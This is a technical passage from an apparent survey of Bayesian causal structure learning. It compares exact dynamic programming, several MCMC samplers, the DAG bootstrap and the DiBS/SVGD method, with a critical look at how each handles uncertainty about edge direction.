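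The probability of an arrow X→Y is the total recalculated using only the parent sets of Y that contain X, divided by the original total. *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) adds a second pass in the opposite direction, which gives the probabilities of all arrows in a total time that still grows like $d \cdot 2^d$.

### How counting orderings distorts direction

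The recursion counts a DAG once for every ordering it fits, which amounts to a uniform prior over orderings. As an earlier section showed, this prior gives the fork A←C→B half of its equivalence class's probability, because the fork fits two orderings, and gives each chain a quarter. With a score-equivalent parameter prior, no amount of observational data changes these proportions. Within the class, the probability that C causes A is ¾ and the entropy is 1.5 bits, compared with ⅔ and 1.58 bits if the three DAGs were equally likely.

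The distortion can be much larger. Suppose C is adjacent to nine other variables, none of which are adjacent to each other, and there are no colliders. The class has ten members, one for each choice of root. If C is the root, the other nine can follow in any of 9! orders. If another variable is the root, it must come first and C second, which leaves 8! orders for the rest. Together, those nine graphs have 9 × 8! = 9! orderings, so the graph with C as the root gets half of the class's probability instead of a tenth. This lowers identification uncertainty from 3.32 to 2.58 bits without any data about direction. A biologist could easily mistake the result for evidence that C is a master regulator.

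The ordering prior also changes the probabilities of whole classes. With three variables, the empty graph has a prior probability of 1/8 instead of 1/25, because it fits all six orderings. Enough data will outweigh this difference between classes, but not the differences between graphs in the same class. Viinikka, Pensar and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs*, therefore consider the bias particularly problematic in causal work.

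### Exact sums and exact samples without the bias

Tian and He (2009), in *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks*, count each DAG exactly once. Let $H(S)$ be the total score of all DAGs on the variables in $S$, and let $T$ be a set of variables without children. Then

$$H(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|+1}\, H(S\setminus T) \prod_{j\in T} \alpha_j(S\setminus T), \qquad H(\emptyset) = 1$$

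A graph with several childless variables appears in several terms, and the alternating signs correct for this overcounting. If every factor equals 1, the formula reduces to Robinson's recurrence for the number of DAGs.

The correction makes the computation slower because each variable is now in $T$, in $S$ but not in $T$, or outside $S$, which gives $3^d$ combinations instead of $2^d$ subsets. Computing the probabilities of all arrows takes time proportional to $d \cdot 3^d$. On 20 variables with at most four parents each, Tian and He's program took 23,083 seconds (more than six hours), while the ordering-based program took 128 seconds. The two programs often gave different arrow probabilities on these data, and Tian and He attribute the differences to the ordering prior.

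These recursions give the probability of an arrow or a parent set. Questions about several arrows at once, such as whether X affects Y through Z, generally require a sample of graphs. *Exact Sampling of Directed Acyclic Graphs from Modular Distributions* draws independent graphs from the exact posterior after a preparation time of roughly $3^d$. Harviainen and Koivisto (2024), in *Faster Perfect Sampling of Bayesian Network Structures*, reduce the expected time to $2.829^d$ and report speedups of several orders of magnitude in practice. With 10,000 independent graphs, the standard error of any estimated probability is at most half a percentage point. Nikzad and Koivisto (2026), in *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling*, consider exact methods practical up to around 25 variables.

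### Structure MCMC

Beyond that size, most analysts who want samples from the posterior use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It moves from graph to graph at random, with rules that make the share of time spent at each graph approach its posterior probability. Structure MCMC, which Madigan and York introduced in 1995, changes one arrow at a time:

1. Start with any DAG $G$, such as the empty one.
2. Pick a DAG $G'$ at random from the neighbours of $G$, which differ from it by one added, deleted or reversed arrow.
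3. Move to $G'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(G' \mid D)}{p(G \mid D)} \cdot \frac{N(G)}{N(G')}\right\}$$
where $N$ is the number of neighbours. Otherwise stay at $G$ and count it again.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The sum over all graphs cancels from the ratio, and so do all but one or two of the factors.

The original version had no reversals, so to turn X→Y into Y→X it had to pass through the graph without an arrow. In the earlier example with slope 1 and both variances 1, that graph is about $10^{15}$ times less probable after 100 cases, so the sampler would almost never make the change. Kuipers and Moffa (2015), in *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*, ran both versions for 50,000 steps on five variables. The runs with reversals stayed around the best graph, while the runs without them never came close to it.

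In larger systems, moving from one good graph to another often requires several changes, and the graphs in between may fit badly. Kuipers and Moffa ran structure MCMC for a million steps on the standard Boston housing data set, which has 14 variables and 506 cases. Different runs ended at different scores, some far below the best.

A stuck run misses whole equivalence classes and so understates finite-sample uncertainty. More data can make this worse, because the probability of a badly fitting graph falls exponentially with the number of cases. The run may also visit only some members of a large class, which makes edge directions look more certain than they are. If equivalent graphs have equal posterior probability, this second error is easy to fix by replacing each sampled DAG with a random member of its class, using the method of Wienöbst and colleagues. Moving between classes remains difficult.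 *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) reports that adding moves within a class didn't fix the slow exploration.

### Order MCMC

Friedman and Koller sample orderings instead of graphs. The score of an ordering is the product of the sums $\alpha_i(U)$ from the dynamic programme, so it sums over every DAG that fits the ordering, which is $2^{190}$ DAGs for 20 variables. The sampler proposes swapping two variables and accepts or rejects the swap based on the ratio of the two orderings' scores. To get a graph from a sampled ordering, it draws each variable's parent set from the variables that come earlier, with probability proportional to the set's factor.

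Each order's score sums over many graphs, so a few low-scoring graphs no longer stop the chain from moving. In all of Kuipers and Moffa's runs on the Boston data, order MCMC reached the highest-scoring graph. It also seemed to spend too much time among graphs with somewhat lower scores, which they suspect is due to the ordering bias.

Order MCMC has the same bias as the faster dynamic programme, since it also counts a DAG once for each ordering it fits. One correction is to weight each sampled graph by one over its number of orderings. He et al. use a version of this for systems of moderate size. In large systems, the number of orderings varies so much between graphs that a few graphs can carry nearly all the weight.

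Redrawing each graph uniformly from its equivalence class is simpler and restores equal probabilities within the class. The classes still have the wrong prior weights, but data can correct for this.

### Edge reversal and partition MCMC

In 2008, Grzegorczyk and Husmeier still sampled DAGs but added a larger move, called edge reversal. The move picks an arrow, removes all arrows into the two variables it joins, and draws new parents for both in proportion to the parent sets' factors, with the chosen arrow reversed. A single step can change many arrows, and the acceptance rule keeps the result unbiased. The move cannot reach every graph by itself, so the sampler mixes it with single-arrow changes.

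Kuipers and Moffa's partition MCMC instead groups DAGs by how their variables divide into ordered layers, so each DAG belongs to exactly one group. The first layer contains the variables without parents, the second contains those left without parents once the first layer is removed, and so on. The fork A←C→B has the layers {C} and {A, B}, while the chain A→C→B has {A}, {C} and {B}. The fork fits two orderings but has only one division into layers, so partition MCMC doesn't count it twice.

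To score a partition, the sampler adds up the factors of each variable's permitted parent sets and multiplies the sums across variables. A variable's parents must come from earlier layers, and at least one must come from the layer immediately before, because otherwise the variable would belong in an earlier layer. The sampler moves between partitions by splitting layers, merging them or moving variables between them, and then draws a DAG from the partition.

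Kuipers and Moffa ran each unbiased method on the Boston data from 100 random starts. Structure MCMC with edge reversal found the best graph most often and partition MCMC least often. On simulated data from a denser graph with 14 variables, partition MCMC did better than edge reversal, and a combination of the two did best.

Another option is to sample equivalence classes directly, so that only the uncertainty about the class has to be simulated. *Causal structure learning with momentum* (2023) does this by alternating between phases of adding and removing edges. Kuipers and Moffa were sceptical of earlier samplers of this kind, which converged more slowly than those on DAGs. They also argued that there was little to gain, since a class contains only about four DAGs on average, but the classes of sparse graphs can be far larger.

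### Gadget and a hundred variables

Scoring a partition requires sums over parent sets, and with 100 variables there are too many sets to add up at every step. Viinikka and colleagues' sampler, Gadget, first picks a small number $K$ of candidate parents for each variable and computes the sums in advance. It finds the total for parent sets with at least one member in the preceding layer by subtracting the total for sets with no member in that layer from the total for all permitted sets. It therefore stores only $2^K$ sums per variable, while an earlier program, BiDAG, stored about $3^K$. For $K = 15$, that is 32,768 sums instead of about 14 million.

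Gadget also runs 16 samplers in parallel, most of them on flattened versions of the posterior, where they can cross improbable regions more easily. The samplers sometimes swap states, so the one sampling the true posterior can reach new regions too.

When the sampler restricts each variable to a set of candidate parents, any parent set that includes a non-candidate gets probability zero, however long the sampler runs. Viinikka and colleagues measured how much posterior probability is lost on simulated systems of 20 variables. With 200 cases and the best possible choice of 12 candidates per variable, the permitted graphs had 90% of the posterior probability on average. To reduce the loss, Gadget also allows any set of up to three parents.

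On simulated systems of 20 and 50 variables, Gadget matched or beat the other samplers at finding which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. Viinikka and colleagues then tested the samplers on data from a 107-variable model of gene expression in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, with a limit of 12 hours per run. Gadget handled 15 candidate parents per variable on every data set, while BiDAG completed fewer than 100 steps on eight of the ten data sets with 1,600 cases. The researchers expected Gadget to scale to several hundred variables.

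Recovering a known network is not the same as sampling the right posterior, and Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*, test the posterior directly. For four data sets with 8 to 20 variables, they compared each sampler's arrow probabilities with reference values from exact methods and recorded the largest error. Their own sampler, Gibby, combines single-arrow changes with moves that redraw whole parent sets. Its largest error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of sampled graphs, about as fast as independent draws would allow. BiDAG's error fell steadily only on the 8-variable data and stayed high on the others. (They left out Gadget, whose code seemed to be unavailable, and noted that another group had reported poor accuracy for it.)

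Part of Gibby's advantage is speed. In a 441-variable network, ordinary structure MCMC accepted fewer than one proposal in 5,000. Gibby skips most of the rejected proposals by randomly drawing how many occur before the next acceptance, which made single-arrow moves about 200 times faster in that network. On two other networks, one with 56 variables and one with more than 200, five Gibby runs gave similar arrow probabilities, while different BiDAG runs often got stuck around different graphs. Exact values aren't available for networks of that size, so the Gibby runs could agree even if they all missed the same graphs.

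Edge reversal always adds the reversed arrow, so it can't move directly to a good graph in which the two variables are not adjacent. Nikzad and Koivisto have since introduced moves that resample the parents of several variables with fewer such constraints, and these outperformed the earlier moves on large data sets.

### The DAG bootstrap

The bootstrap does not require a posterior. The analyst resamples the data with replacement, keeping the number of cases the same, and runs any method that returns a single graph. After repeating this at least a hundred times, the analyst reports how often each arrow appeared. These frequencies measure how much the chosen method's answer would vary between samples. They are not posterior probabilities, although they look like them.

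Take the earlier BGe example with two variables, 100 cases and a uniform prior over the three DAGs. Suppose the search returns the graph with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of X→Y because X comes first in the file. The bootstrap frequencies below are approximate, assuming the usual spread of a resampled correlation in Gaussian data:

| Sample correlation | Posterior of X→Y | Posterior of Y→X | Bootstrap frequency of X→Y | Bootstrap frequency of Y→X |
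| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 47% | 78% | 0% |

X→Y and Y→X have the same score in every bootstrap resample, so a fixed tie-breaking rule always determines the direction, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about it. With more data, the bootstrap frequency of X→Y approaches 100%, while its posterior probability approaches ½. If the software broke ties at random, the bootstrap would split evenly between the two directions. The reported identification uncertainty therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule, which is unrelated to causation.

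Recording the CPDAG of each result instead of the DAG avoids this error, because the edge then appears without a direction. The frequencies still differ from posterior probabilities. At a correlation of 0, the posterior probability that there is an edge is 11%, but an edge appears in only about 2% of resamples. The bootstrap records only the highest-scoring graph from each resample, so a graph that always scores slightly below the best one gets a frequency of zero.

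Kuipers and Moffa note that the approximation gets worse farther from the best graph, and that searching for the best ordering or partition in every resample takes about as much computation as sampling from the posterior.

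## DiBS: turning graph inference into a continuous problem

The samplers in the previous section jump from graph to graph and need a marginal likelihood for each graph they consider. This likelihood is an integral that has no closed form when the mechanisms are neural networks. *DiBS* (differentiable Bayesian structure learning; Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) instead describes each graph by a set of real numbers, so that a program can search with gradients, as in training a neural network. The translation into real numbers is exact, but the program must then approximate a distribution over hundreds of dimensions with about thirty points. This approximation can distort both the uncertainty from limited data and the uncertainty from non-identifiability.

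### Two vectors per variable

DiBS gives each variable $i$ two vectors of $k$ real numbers, $u_i$ for its role as a cause and $v_i$ for its role as an effect. The matrices $U$ and $V$ collect these vectors, and together they form the latent variable $Z$. Given $Z$, each possible arrow is present or absent independently of the others, with probability

$$p(i \to j \mid Z) = \sigma(\alpha\, u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

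The positive number $\alpha$ controls how close these probabilities are to 0 or 1. Arrows from a variable to itself have probability 0.

For two variables and $k = 2$, take $u_X = (1, 0)$, $v_X = (1, -2)$, $u_Y = (0, 1)$ and $v_Y = (2, 1)$. Then $u_X \cdot v_Y = 2$ and $u_Y \cdot v_X = -2$, so with $\alpha = 1$ the arrow X→Y has probability 0.88 and Y→X has probability 0.12. Since the arrows are independent, this $Z$ gives probability 0.78 to X→Y alone, 0.01 to Y→X alone, 0.10 to no arrow and 0.10 to both arrows.

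If $k$ is at least the number of variables $d$, $Z$ can represent any directed graph. Lorch and colleagues normally set $k = d$, so $Z$ has 800 numbers for 20 variables, though vectors of 10 or 15 numbers worked nearly as well. They also tried using one number per possible arrow, which is simpler but gave significantly worse results. They guess that shared vectors make the posterior smoother, so gradient methods get stuck less often.

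### A penalty for cycles

Nothing so far stops $Z$ from producing cycles. Write $G$ for the matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if the graph contains $i \to j$, and 0 otherwise. The entries of $G^m$ count the walks of $m$ arrows from one variable to another, so its diagonal counts walks that return to their starting point. A DAG has none. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, used this fact to turn acyclicity into a smooth equation, adding up the diagonals of all powers with a matrix exponential. DiBS uses a polynomial version from *DAG-GNN* (2019), which is easier to program:

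$$h(G) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left[\left(I + \tfrac{1}{d}G\right)^{d}\right] - d$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The function is 0 for a DAG and positive for any other graph. With two variables, the matrix inside the trace is $I + G + \tfrac14 G^2$:

- If the only arrow is X→Y, then $G^2 = 0$, the trace is 2 and $h = 0$.
- If both arrows are present, then $G^2 = I$, the trace is 2 + ½ and $h = ½$.

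Longer cycles add less to $h$. With three variables, a cycle between two of them gives $h = 2/3$, while a cycle through all three gives $h = 1/9$.

The prior on $Z$ penalises the expected value of $h$:

$$p_\beta(Z) \;\propto\; \exp\!\bigl(-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}[h(G)]\bigr)\prod_{ij}\mathcal{N}(z_{ij};\, 0,\, \sigma_z^2)$$

The normal densities keep the vectors from growing without limit, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both arrows occur together with probability 0.105, so the expected $h$ is about 0.052. The penalty multiplies the prior density by 0.95 if $\beta = 1$ and by 0.005 if $\beta = 100$. An analyst who expects few arrows can multiply the prior by another factor that favours sparse graphs.

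Zheng and colleagues apply their function to squared slopes so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel, but squaring also makes the gradient of the penalty zero at every DAG, as *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) proves for the polynomial version. DiBS doesn't need to square its matrix entries, since they are never negative. But $\sigma$ is nearly flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so the penalty can still lose its effect on $Z$.

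### From graphs to the latent variable

Suppose we want the posterior average of some quantity $f(G)$, which could be 1 if the graph contains X→Y and 0 if it doesn't. Lorch and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid D)}[f(G)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(Z\mid D)}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}[f(G)\,p(D\mid G)]}{\mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}[p(D\mid G)]}\right]$$

The fraction is the average of $f$ over the graphs that $Z$ can produce, weighted by their probability given $Z$ and the data. Suppose $Z$ gives X→Y probability ½ and rules out Y→X. In the earlier BGe example, with 100 cases and a sample correlation of 0.3, the arrow raised the marginal likelihood by a factor of 7.7. The fraction is then 7.7/(7.7 + 1) ≈ 0.89. Averaging such fractions over the posterior of $Z$ gives the posterior probability of the arrow.

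The derivation is exact up to this point. The prior over graphs in this identity is the average of $p(G \mid Z)$ over the prior on $Z$, and it still gives cyclic graphs some probability when $\beta$ is finite.

When the marginal likelihood $p(D \mid G)$ has no closed form, DiBS infers the mechanism parameters $\Theta$ together with $Z$. The identity then holds with $p(D \mid G)$ replaced by $p(\Theta \mid G)\,p(D \mid G, \Theta)$, which is as easy to compute for neural networks as for linear mechanisms.

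### The gradient of the log posterior

By Bayes' rule, $\log p(Z \mid D)$ equals $\log p(Z) + \log p(D \mid Z) - \log p(D)$. The last term contains the infeasible sum over all graphs, but it doesn't depend on $Z$, so its gradient is zero. The middle term is the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}_{p(G \mid Z)}[p(D \mid G)]$, and the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument. Therefore

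$$\nabla_Z \log p(Z\mid D) = \nabla_Z \log p(Z) + \frac{\nabla_Z\, \mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}[p(D\mid G)]}{\mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}[p(D\mid G)]}$$

The second term is easy to work out when there is only one possible arrow. Let $s = \alpha\, u_X \cdot v_Y$, so that the arrow has probability $\sigma(s)$. The derivative with respect to $s$ is the arrow's probability after reweighting by the data minus its probability before. In the example this is 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39, which pushes the arrow's probability up. With a sample correlation of 0, where the arrow multiplied the marginal likelihood by 0.06, the derivative is 0.06 − 0.50 = −0.44.

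Twenty variables allow 380 arrows and so $2^{380}$ directed graphs, which is too many to sum over, so the program has to estimate both expectations from a sample. Lorch and colleagues draw 128 graphs at each step. They estimate the denominator as the average likelihood of these graphs. The numerator is harder to estimate because a small change in $Z$ usually leaves a sampled graph unchanged. They use two estimators for it.

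The score-function estimator rewrites the numerator as an average that needs no derivative of the likelihood:

$$\nabla_Z\, \mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}[p(D\mid G)] = \mathbb{E}_{p(G\mid Z)}\bigl[(p(D\mid G) - b)\,\nabla_Z \log p(G\mid Z)\bigr]$$

Each sampled graph moves $Z$ in the direction that makes that graph more probable, by an amount proportional to its likelihood. This works with any score computable for ordinary graphs, including BGe. The estimate of the numerator is correct on average but very noisy, because one of the 128 graphs may have a likelihood thousands of times higher than the rest. A well-chosen constant $b$ reduces the noise, but Lorch and colleagues left it at 0.

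The Gumbel-softmax estimator replaces whole arrows with fractions of arrows. If $L$ is drawn from the standard logistic distribution, then $L + s > 0$ with probability $\sigma(s)$, so one can sample a whole arrow by drawing $L$ and including the arrow if $L + s$ is positive. The estimator instead uses $\sigma(L + s)$ as the fraction of an arrow to include. For example, if $s = 0$ and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.73. This fraction changes smoothly with $Z$, so it can be differentiated with respect to $Z$ in the ordinary way.

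The likelihood must then be defined for fractional arrows. In a linear model, the fraction multiplies the slope, so 0.73 of an arrow with slope 2 acts like a slope of 1.46. In a neural network, the fraction multiplies the input. The estimates are less noisy than those of the score-function method but slightly biased, because the original problem doesn't include fractional graphs.

In 2021, Lorch and colleagues used the score-function estimator for BGe and Gumbel-softmax for models with explicit parameters. They always used Gumbel-softmax for the cycle penalty, which is a polynomial and accepts fractional edge values. The current DiBS documentation describes a BGe score that also accepts fractional values, so BGe no longer requires the noisier score-function estimator.

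### Stein variational gradient descent

Following the gradient from one starting point would lead to a single peak of the posterior. To approximate the whole distribution, DiBS uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed as a general method. It is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a family of distributions that is easy to handle. Here the approximation is a set of $M$ points, called particles, and each particle is a complete value of $Z$. One step moves a particle $z$ by a small multiple of

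$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[K(z_m, z)\,\nabla_{z_m}\log p(z_m\mid D) + \nabla_{z_m}K(z_m, z)\Bigr]$$

The kernel $K(z, z') = \exp(-\lVert z - z'\rVert^2/\gamma)$ is close to 1 for nearby particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term pulls $z$ towards regions of high posterior probability, using the gradients of all nearby particles. The second term equals $\tfrac{2}{\gamma}(z - z_m)K(z_m, z)$ and pushes $z$ away from its neighbours. With one particle there is no repulsion, and the method climbs to a peak of the posterior. Lorch and colleagues note that in the linear Gaussian case this single-particle version is close to Zheng and colleagues' method.

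For example, when two particles approximate a standard normal target with $\gamma = 2$, they come to rest at about −0.74 and 0.74, where attraction and repulsion cancel. Their variance is 0.55, compared with 1 for the target. A smaller $\gamma$ weakens the repulsion between distant particles, and as $\gamma$ goes to zero, both particles end up at the target's peak.

SVGD's approximation improves with more particles but worsens in higher dimensions. *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the repulsion between particles can weaken as the dimension grows, and *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that SVGD "severely underestimates" the variance of high-dimensional Gaussians. For a 20-variable problem, DiBS uses 30 particles in 800 dimensions when the parameters are integrated out, and the dimension is higher when it infers the parameters too.

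Theory gives only a weak guarantee for so few particles. Shi and Mackey (2022), in *A Finite-Particle Convergence Rate for Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proved the first bound on the error with $n$ particles. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log\log n}$, which is 0.90 for 30 particles and 0.62 for a million. They suspect the true rate is better.

The repulsion also acts on the vectors rather than the graphs. Changing the sign of every number in $U$ and $V$ leaves the products $u_i \cdot v_j$ the same, so two particles can be far apart yet encode the same graph. Lorch and colleagues tried kernels that ignore such differences, but these performed worse.

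### From particles to graphs

The complete algorithm for the graph posterior is short:

1. Draw the starting particles from the prior.
2. Estimate the gradient of the log posterior at each particle.
3. Move all the particles by one SVGD step.
4. Increase $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and go back to step 2. Stop after 3,000 rounds.
5. Turn each particle into one graph that contains $i \to j$ exactly when $u_i \cdot v_j > 0$. Discard the graph if it has a cycle, which happens rarely.

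Annealing $\alpha$, which means raising it gradually, turns a smooth problem into a discrete one. In the linear runs with 20 variables, $\alpha$ reached 600. At that value, an arrow with $u_i \cdot v_j = 0.01$ has a probability of 0.998, up from 0.50 at $\alpha = 1$. Each particle then represents a single graph, so the fraction in the expectation formula reduces to the value of $f$ for that graph, and posterior averages become averages over particles. However, late in the run, a particle gets almost no signal from the data about changing its graph.

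Raising $\beta$ to 3,000 removes cycles, but it also limits how DiBS can represent doubt about direction. Suppose two variables are certainly connected and both directions are equally probable. A single particle cannot represent this by giving each arrow probability ½, because a quarter of the graphs sampled from it would contain both arrows. The expected $h$ would be 1/8, and the penalty would multiply the prior density by $e^{-375}$. Each particle therefore has to represent one direction, and identification uncertainty can appear only as differences in direction between particles.

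*Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) uses DiBS without increasing $\alpha$ and draws 40 graphs from each of 5 particles, which gives 200 graphs with less computation. But if the cycle penalty is strong, graphs from the same particle can differ much more easily in which arrows they contain than in which way those arrows point. The penalty schedule also needs care. In *Differentiable Bayesian Structure Learning with Acyclicity Assurance* (2023), Tran, Nguyen and colleagues object that such schedules take many steps and that the right one varies greatly between problems.

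### DiBS+ and its weights

There are so many possible graphs that nearly all 30 particles end at different ones. Plain DiBS gives each particle a probability of 1/30, even if one fits the data thousands of times better than another. The variant DiBS+ weights each particle by its unnormalised posterior probability, $p(G)\,p(D \mid G)$. Lorch and colleagues write that they have no "strong theoretical justification" for this weighting.

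If three particles hold different graphs with log scores of −1000, −1003 and −1010, their weights are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00004, which are the correct relative probabilities of those graphs. But if several particles share a graph, the evidence counts twice, once through the number of particles and again through their weights. Suppose 24 particles hold a graph with posterior probability 0.8 and 6 hold the only alternative. The unweighted shares, 0.8 and 0.2, are already correct, and weighting changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. Equivalent graphs with the same prior get the same weight under BGe, so the weights can't correct an uneven split of the particles between them.

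When DiBS also infers the parameters, DiBS+ weights each particle by $p(G)\,p(\Theta \mid G)\,p(D \mid G, \Theta)$ at the particle's own parameter values, without averaging over other values. An unnecessary arrow with a slope near zero multiplies this weight by about 0.4, the height of the standard normal prior at zero, whatever the sample size. BGe penalizes such an arrow much more strongly, and its penalty grows with the sample size.

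### Simulated networks in 2021

Lorch and colleagues tested DiBS on random networks with 20 and 50 variables and about two arrows per variable. They generated 30 networks for each setting and gave every method 100 observations. Each method represented the posterior with 30 samples, except that DiBS used 10 particles for neural networks with 50 variables.

They measured the expected SHD, which is the average number of edge changes between the CPDAG of a posterior graph and that of the true graph. They also measured the area under the ROC curve for individual arrows (AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 1). Finally, they checked how well each posterior predicted new observations and interventions.

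| Mechanisms | Variables | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, BGe score | 20 | DiBS+ competitive with the other methods on all measures |
| Linear, BGe score | 50 | DiBS and DiBS+ competitive on graphs, worse than others at predicting data |
| Linear, graph and parameters together | 20 and 50 | DiBS+ best overall |
| Neural networks | 20 and 50 | DiBS and DiBS+ better overall than MCMC |

The DiBS paper attributes the weaker BGe result with 50 variables to noise in the score-function estimator. The neural networks had a total of 2,220 weights and biases for 20 variables and 13,050 for 50. No earlier work known to the researchers had computed a posterior over such models. With 20 variables and 30 particles, a run on a GPU took just over a minute for linear mechanisms and about 18 minutes for neural networks.

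The experiments compared DiBS with a limited set of methods. The MCMC methods changed one arrow at a time, and such samplers easily get stuck, as the previous section described. Lorch and colleagues left out order MCMC because it usually limits the number of parents, and they didn't test partition MCMC. The results therefore show an advantage over simple samplers and the bootstrap, mainly for models in which the better samplers don't apply.

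We also learn little about identification uncertainty from these experiments. In the simulations with explicit parameters, every noise term had variance 0.1, and DiBS was given this value. That makes the whole DAG identifiable, so all remaining uncertainty came from the small sample. With BGe the whole DAG isn't identifiable, but the expected SHD compares CPDAGs, so it can't show whether a method spreads its probability properly over an equivalence class.

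### Protein signalling

Lorch and colleagues then used a standard data set of measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 human immune cells. They treated the network biologists agree on for how these proteins affect one another as the truth. The figures are averages over 30 random restarts. PC and GES are two established algorithms that return an equivalence class, and here they are combined with the bootstrap.

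| Model | Method | Expected SHD | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, BGe score | Structure MCMC | 34.0 | 0.616 |
| | Bootstrap with PC | 25.5 | 0.566 |
| | Bootstrap with GES | 33.7 | 0.641 |
| | DiBS | 37.4 | 0.647 |
| | DiBS+ | 34.7 | 0.629 |
| Linear, with parameters | MCMC, joint moves | 37.3 | 0.551 |
| | MCMC, alternating moves | 30.5 | 0.527 |
| | DiBS | 23.4 | 0.598 |
| | DiBS+ | 22.9 | 0.557 |
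| Neural networks | MCMC, joint moves | 25.2 | 0.526 |
| | MCMC, alternating moves | 35.1 | 0.540 |
| | DiBS | 22.6 | 0.577 |
| | DiBS+ | 22.8 | 0.535 |

DiBS has the best figure in each column, but with different models. Its AUROC lead over the bootstrap with GES is 0.006, far less than the standard deviation of 0.047 between restarts. Lorch and colleagues describe the highest AUROC as the best-calibrated confidence in arrows, but AUROC measures only how well a method ranks true arrows above false ones. A method that gave every true arrow a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.8 would have an AUROC of 1.

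The SHD figures partly reflect how many arrows each method returns. DiBS with BGe averaged 39 arrows, out of 55 possible pairs, while the versions with explicit parameters averaged about 13. In another run with neural networks and the noise variance set to 1, MCMC with joint moves reached an SHD of 18.4, lower than any in the table, but its AUROC was 0.501, so its arrow probabilities were no better than chance.

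In the models with parameters, Lorch and colleagues also fixed all noise variances at 0.1, although they had standardised each protein to variance 1. A protein without parents consists only of noise in these models, so its variance should be 0.1, not 1. Every DAG has at least one such variable, so no graph can fit these data properly. The researchers tried other noise levels too, and with a noise variance of 1, linear DiBS improved to an SHD of 20.3 and an AUROC of 0.601.

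### Testing directions on four variables

The appendix contains a direct test of identification uncertainty. The true graph has four variables and four arrows. Two of the arrows form a collider, $x_1 \to x_3 \leftarrow x_2$, which observational data can identify. The other two connect $x_1$, $x_0$ and $x_2$, and such data cannot determine their directions. The equivalence class contains three graphs, which differ only in how these two arrows point.

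With so few variables, Lorch and colleagues could compute the exact posterior for 100 observations with the BGe score. They compared it with DiBS, averaging over 30 random starts:

| Pattern | DiBS | DiBS+ | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 \to x_0 \to x_2$ | 0.134 | 0.216 | 0.298 |
| $x_1 \leftarrow x_0 \to x_2$ | 0.223 | 0.409 | 0.311 |
| $x_1 \leftarrow x_0 \leftarrow x_2$ | 0.103 | 0.298 | 0.297 |
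| $x_1 \to x_0 \leftarrow x_2$ | 0.201 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| $x_1 \to x_3 \leftarrow x_2$ | 0.338 | 0.934 | 0.914 |

DiBS+ is nearly right about the identifiable collider. Plain DiBS gives it a probability of only 0.338, because badly fitting particles count as much as well-fitting ones. For the non-identifiable arrows, DiBS+ correctly treats three patterns as plausible. They should be about equally probable, but DiBS+ makes one almost twice as probable as another, and the weights can't correct this kind of error.

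Lorch and colleagues conclude that DiBS+ quantifies both kinds of uncertainty correctly, but averaging over 30 starts makes the test too easy. Suppose each run put all its particles on one member of the class, chosen at random. Each run would assign all the probability to one set of directions, and the average over runs would still show about a third for each pattern, but an analyst normally does only one run. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues later found that, with five variables, DiBS gave posteriors with very low entropy (discussed in a later section).

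### What thirty graphs can represent

Thirty particles could not list a large equivalence class, even if they were perfect draws from the posterior. Ten arrows that can be reversed independently give 1,024 equivalent graphs, of which thirty particles cover at most 3%. Sparse graphs can easily have classes of this size. The true entropy within this class is 10 bits, but thirty equally weighted graphs have an entropy of at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, so computing the entropy directly from the particles would miss more than half of the identification uncertainty.

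Estimating the probability of a single arrow takes fewer graphs. If an arrow has probability ½, thirty independent draws estimate it with a standard error of 0.09. But SVGD particles are not independent draws, and the analyst cannot tell from the output how much posterior probability lies on graphs that no particle reached. If thirty particles all fall in one equivalence class, the data may have determined the class, or the particles may have started close together and stayed there.

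With BGe and a prior that treats equivalent graphs alike, the analyst can correct the uncertainty within classes after the run by applying the method of Wienöbst and colleagues to each particle's class. In the example with ten reversible arrows, one particle in the right class is enough to recover all 10 bits. The correction doesn't help if no particle is in the right class, and it doesn't apply to the models with equal noise variances, where equivalent graphs have different likelihoods.

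## Other learned posteriors: orderings, edge-by-edge construction and trained networks

DiBS represents the posterior with about thirty graphs. Other methods train a model that can generate any number of graphs. Extra graphs help only if the model can express the right distribution. The simplest kind of model, which stores one probability for each arrow, cannot express it.

### Why a probability for each arrow is not enough

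Suppose the data leave only A→C→B, A←C→B and A←C←B, all equally probable. Then C→A and C→B each have probability 2/3, while A→C and B→C each have probability 1/3. If we keep only these four numbers and choose the direction of each edge independently, we get:

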